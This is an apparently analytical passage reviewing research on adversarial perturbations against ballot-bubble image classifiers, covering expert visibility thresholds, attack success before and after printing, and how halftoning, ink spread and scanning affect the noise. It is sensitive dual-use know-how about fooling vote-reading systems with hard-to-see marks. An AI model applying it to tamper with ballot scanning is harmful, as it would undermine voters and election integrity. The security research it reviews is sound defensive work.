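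In the sparse settings, the darkness of each speck seems to matter more than the number of specks. Experts accepted 20 pixels that each changed by up to 64 levels in 23 of the 24 judgments, but accepted ten pixels that could turn fully black in only nine. The comparison isn't exact, because the ten black pixels can contain twice as much ink in total. No setting between one and ten pixels was tested, so the true limit for fully black pixels could lie anywhere in that range.

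A change of 64 levels is more than ten times the Chou–Li threshold for a white background, and even 16 levels is well above it. But the threshold doesn't account for the size of the specks. At 40 cm, one ballot pixel covers about 1.1 minutes of arc, so the eye blurs it into the surrounding paper, as it does a single pixel on a screen. Mahmood and colleagues likewise judged dense noise unnoticeable up to 8 levels on a screen and 16 levels on paper.

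The panel's answers were not fully consistent. A cap of 255 levels is the same as no cap, yet in five judgments an expert accepted 20 pixels with that cap after accepting no more than ten uncapped pixels for the same model. The specks may have been in different positions in the two sets of pictures, or the experts may have been unsure. The researchers don't say whether the experts examined the paper itself or enlarged scans. Enlargement would make a 0.13 mm speck much easier to see.

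### Success before and after printing

Each test used 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles that the models had classified correctly. A success rate of 50% usually means the attack worked on every blank bubble and no filled ones. The table gives success rates at the panel's settings, before printing and after printing and scanning.

| Kind | SVM | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | CaiT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
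| L∞ | 50% → 42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 46% | 75% → 22% |
| L2 | 50% → 45% | 100% → 5% | 100% → 1% | 50% → 50% | 75% → 25% |
| L1 | 50% → 40% | 50% → 29% | 100% → 3% | 50% → 50% | 63% → 30% |
| L0 | 0% → 0% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| L0 with a cap | 0% → 4% | 46% → 0% | 50% → 0% | 0% → 8% | 24% → 3% |
| L0 with the σ-map | 0% → 0% | 50% → 0% | 44% → 3% | 7% → 4% | 25% → 2% |

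Before printing, L2 attacks did best, very slightly ahead of L∞. After printing, L1 did best on three models and L2 on the SVM. The sparse attacks had almost no effect once printed.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an early test with printed and photographed pictures and measures such losses by the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working. For 16-level dense noise on ballots, this rate was roughly 17% on the SVM and 8% on CaiT, but 100% on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. In the earlier test by Mahmood and colleagues, 16-level noise on printed blank bubbles followed a similar pattern, succeeding 100% of the time against the SVM and 86% against CaiT, but 0% against VGG-16 and 4% against ResNet-20.

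The result for CaiT depends heavily on the setting. At 8 levels, the most that any expert accepted for this model, printed dense noise succeeded 3% of the time instead of 46%. At the highest L1 setting that any expert accepted for CaiT, the success rate falls from 50% to 25%. The L2 result is more convincing because four of the six experts accepted a setting of 2 or more. On the SVM, at least four of the six accepted each of the three dense settings, so there is better reason to think that hard-to-see noise can survive printing.

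The small success rates for sparse attacks are more likely to come from printing or scanning errors than from the perturbations. Printed examples succeeded against CaiT 8% of the time with the cap at 64 levels and 9% with the cap at 4 levels, even though the 4-level version never worked before printing.

### Why one pixel is a poor test of sparsity

The single-pixel L0 attack's failure on paper doesn't show that printing destroys sparse changes, because the attack rarely worked before printing. It succeeded on only 0.2% of pictures against ResNet-20, while the σ-map version succeeded on 44%. Plain L0 permits every one-pixel change that the σ-map permits, so the best possible plain attack must do at least as well. The plain search evidently missed pixels that work, which partly explains its low success rate.

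The σ-map was also much looser than in the original work. Croce and Hein used a strength, κ, of 0.4 for small photographs, while the ballot researchers used 10 or 30. If κ has the same meaning in both cases, a local deviation of less than 3 levels is enough to let a pixel turn fully black. The map then hardly limits the size of the changes, so the results provide little evidence of how visible the intended faint changes would be.

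A fairer comparison gives sparse and dense attacks the same limit on total change. The panel's L1 setting and an L0 attack on 20 pixels both allow a total change of 5,100 levels.

| Model | L1, spread as the attack chooses | L0, 20 pixels by any amount |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50% → 40% | 41% → 24% |
| VGG-16 | 50% → 29% | 50% → 41% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% → 3% | 50% → 36% |
| CaiT | 50% → 50% | 5% → 6% |

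The sparse L0 attack survived printing much better on the two convolutional networks, but the L1 attack did better on the SVM and CaiT, both before and after printing. So neither sparse nor dense changes survive better in general. With 200 changed pixels, a tenth of the picture, the L0 attack succeeded about 50% of the time on every model, both before and after printing, but no expert accepted more than ten changed pixels.

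Small differences in success rate after printing deserve little weight. The researchers tested 20 uncapped pixels twice, once as an L0 attack and once as a capped attack whose 255-level cap imposed no limit. Success rates were identical on all four models before printing but differed by 5 to 10 percentage points afterward.

### From grey pixels to printed dots

A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey with a pattern of black dots too small to see individually, a technique called halftoning. Mahmood and colleagues printed at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned at 200, so each pixel of the picture had room for 6 × 6 printer dots. On white paper, a change of 64 levels corresponds to about nine of these 36 dots, 16 levels to about two, and 4 levels to about half a dot. The printer therefore can't accurately reproduce a change of 4 levels in a single pixel, although it can approximate it over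 several pixels.

Error diffusion, a common form of halftoning, rounds each pixel to black or white and passes the rounding error to its neighbours. An even grey 16 levels below white prints as roughly one black dot in every 16 positions. This preserves the average brightness but may not preserve the exact pattern of dense noise. *Error Diffusion Halftoning Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes this method as a defence and reports that halftoning can filter out adversarial perturbations while keeping the picture highly recognisable.

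Ink also spreads, which makes dots larger and the print darker than intended. Small dots grow the most in proportion to their size. If ink spreads by 10 micrometres on every side, a black square the size of a ballot pixel grows in area by about a third, while a single 1,200-dpi printer dot nearly quadruples in area.

In *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2021) measured how much printing and scanning degraded packaging codes made of random black and white cells about 30 micrometres wide. They printed the codes on industrial printers, scanned them and applied an automatic threshold to turn each grey value into black or white. Between 12.5% and 20% of the cells came out wrong, with more errors in codes that contained more black. A trained neural network reduced the errors to between 1.7% and 7.6%, so the scan still contained much of the pattern.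 A ballot pixel is about four times as wide as one of these cells and should survive more easily.

The scanner blurs the picture further. *Low-Cost Anti-Copying 2D Barcode by Exploiting Channel Noise Characteristics* (2020) lists intensity changes, scaling, rotation and loss of fine detail among the typical distortions of printing and scanning. Even a small misalignment can weaken a sparse change. If a black pixel on white paper lands half a pixel off both horizontally and vertically, the scanner spreads it over four pixels, each about 64 levels darker than the paper. A pixel that was 64 levels darker than the paper becomes four pixels, each 16 levels darker.

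Thresholding can remove such specks. With a cut-off at mid-grey, white paper that darkens by 16 or even 64 levels still becomes white. The ballot researchers kept the scans in greyscale, so thresholding does not explain their results. It would matter for systems that first convert documents to black and white, as many text-recognition programs do.

Mahmood and colleagues found that printing and scanning unaltered bubbles lowered ResNet-20's accuracy from 100% to 76% and the SVM's from 94% to 81%. They blamed halftoning and the limited range of printed greys, and observed that the prints were darker and noisier, but they did not test these causes separately. Cleaning each scan with a neural network brought ResNet-20 back to nearly 100% and the SVM to 92%. The network also blurs the scans slightly, which may have removed some of the adversarial noise. They computed the noise without accounting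 for printing or cleaning, so its survival rate is not an upper limit.

The follow-up compared the printed noise with the digital noise using three measures. The typical error was between 14 and 20 levels per pixel, about as large as the dense noise itself. L0 noise changed least by two of the measures, average error and SSIM, partly because a one-pixel perturbation leaves almost nothing to reproduce wrongly. Yet it was the least effective on paper. None of the measures predicted which attacks would succeed, and the researchers offer no tested explanation for L1's advantage. The settings could account for some of it, since the one the panel chose for L1 allows four times as much total change as the one it chose for the capped sparse attack.

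### Dark-pixel masks on a white page

In a blank bubble, only the printed outline is dark. For an oval 40 pixels long and 25 wide, an outline two pixels thick has about 200 pixels, or 10% of the picture. A mask over the darkest 30% would also cover about 400 pixels of white paper, where noise has the same problem as MIRAGE's on a light advertisement. A filled bubble has many more dark pixels, but the voter adds that ink after the ballot is printed, so the ink can't contain noise computed beforehand.

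Restricting the noise to the outline would not help much either. Every pixel in a line two pixels thick touches white paper, so by the brightest-neighbour rule its visibility threshold is as low as the paper's. Solid black can't get darker, and making a black pixel 16 levels lighter means leaving about two of its 36 printer dots blank. Each gap would be about 21 micrometres wide, and ink spreading by 10 micrometres from both sides would almost close it.

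Larger gaps might survive, but they could be easy to see in a solid black area. Suppose the paper reflects 85% of the light and the ink 4%. Leaving 6% of a black area blank more than doubles the light it reflects, while covering 6% of a white area with ink reduces its reflected light by only about 6%. Brighter room lighting brightens the ink and the paper in proportion, so it does not hide this difference as it can on a screen.

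Changed pixels are harder to notice at the edge of the print than in its dark interior. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues studied pictures in which every pixel is either black or white in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020). An isolated pixel of the wrong colour stood out clearly, so they allowed changes only where black and white areas meet. A changed pixel there looks like a small irregularity in the outline instead of a separate speck. They had to change slightly more pixels, but judged from example pictures that the result was much less noticeable. The ballot researchers did not test edge placement on its own. Their σ-map attack comes closest, since it can change pixels along the curved parts of an oval, but it can also change any patch of paper with a little grain.
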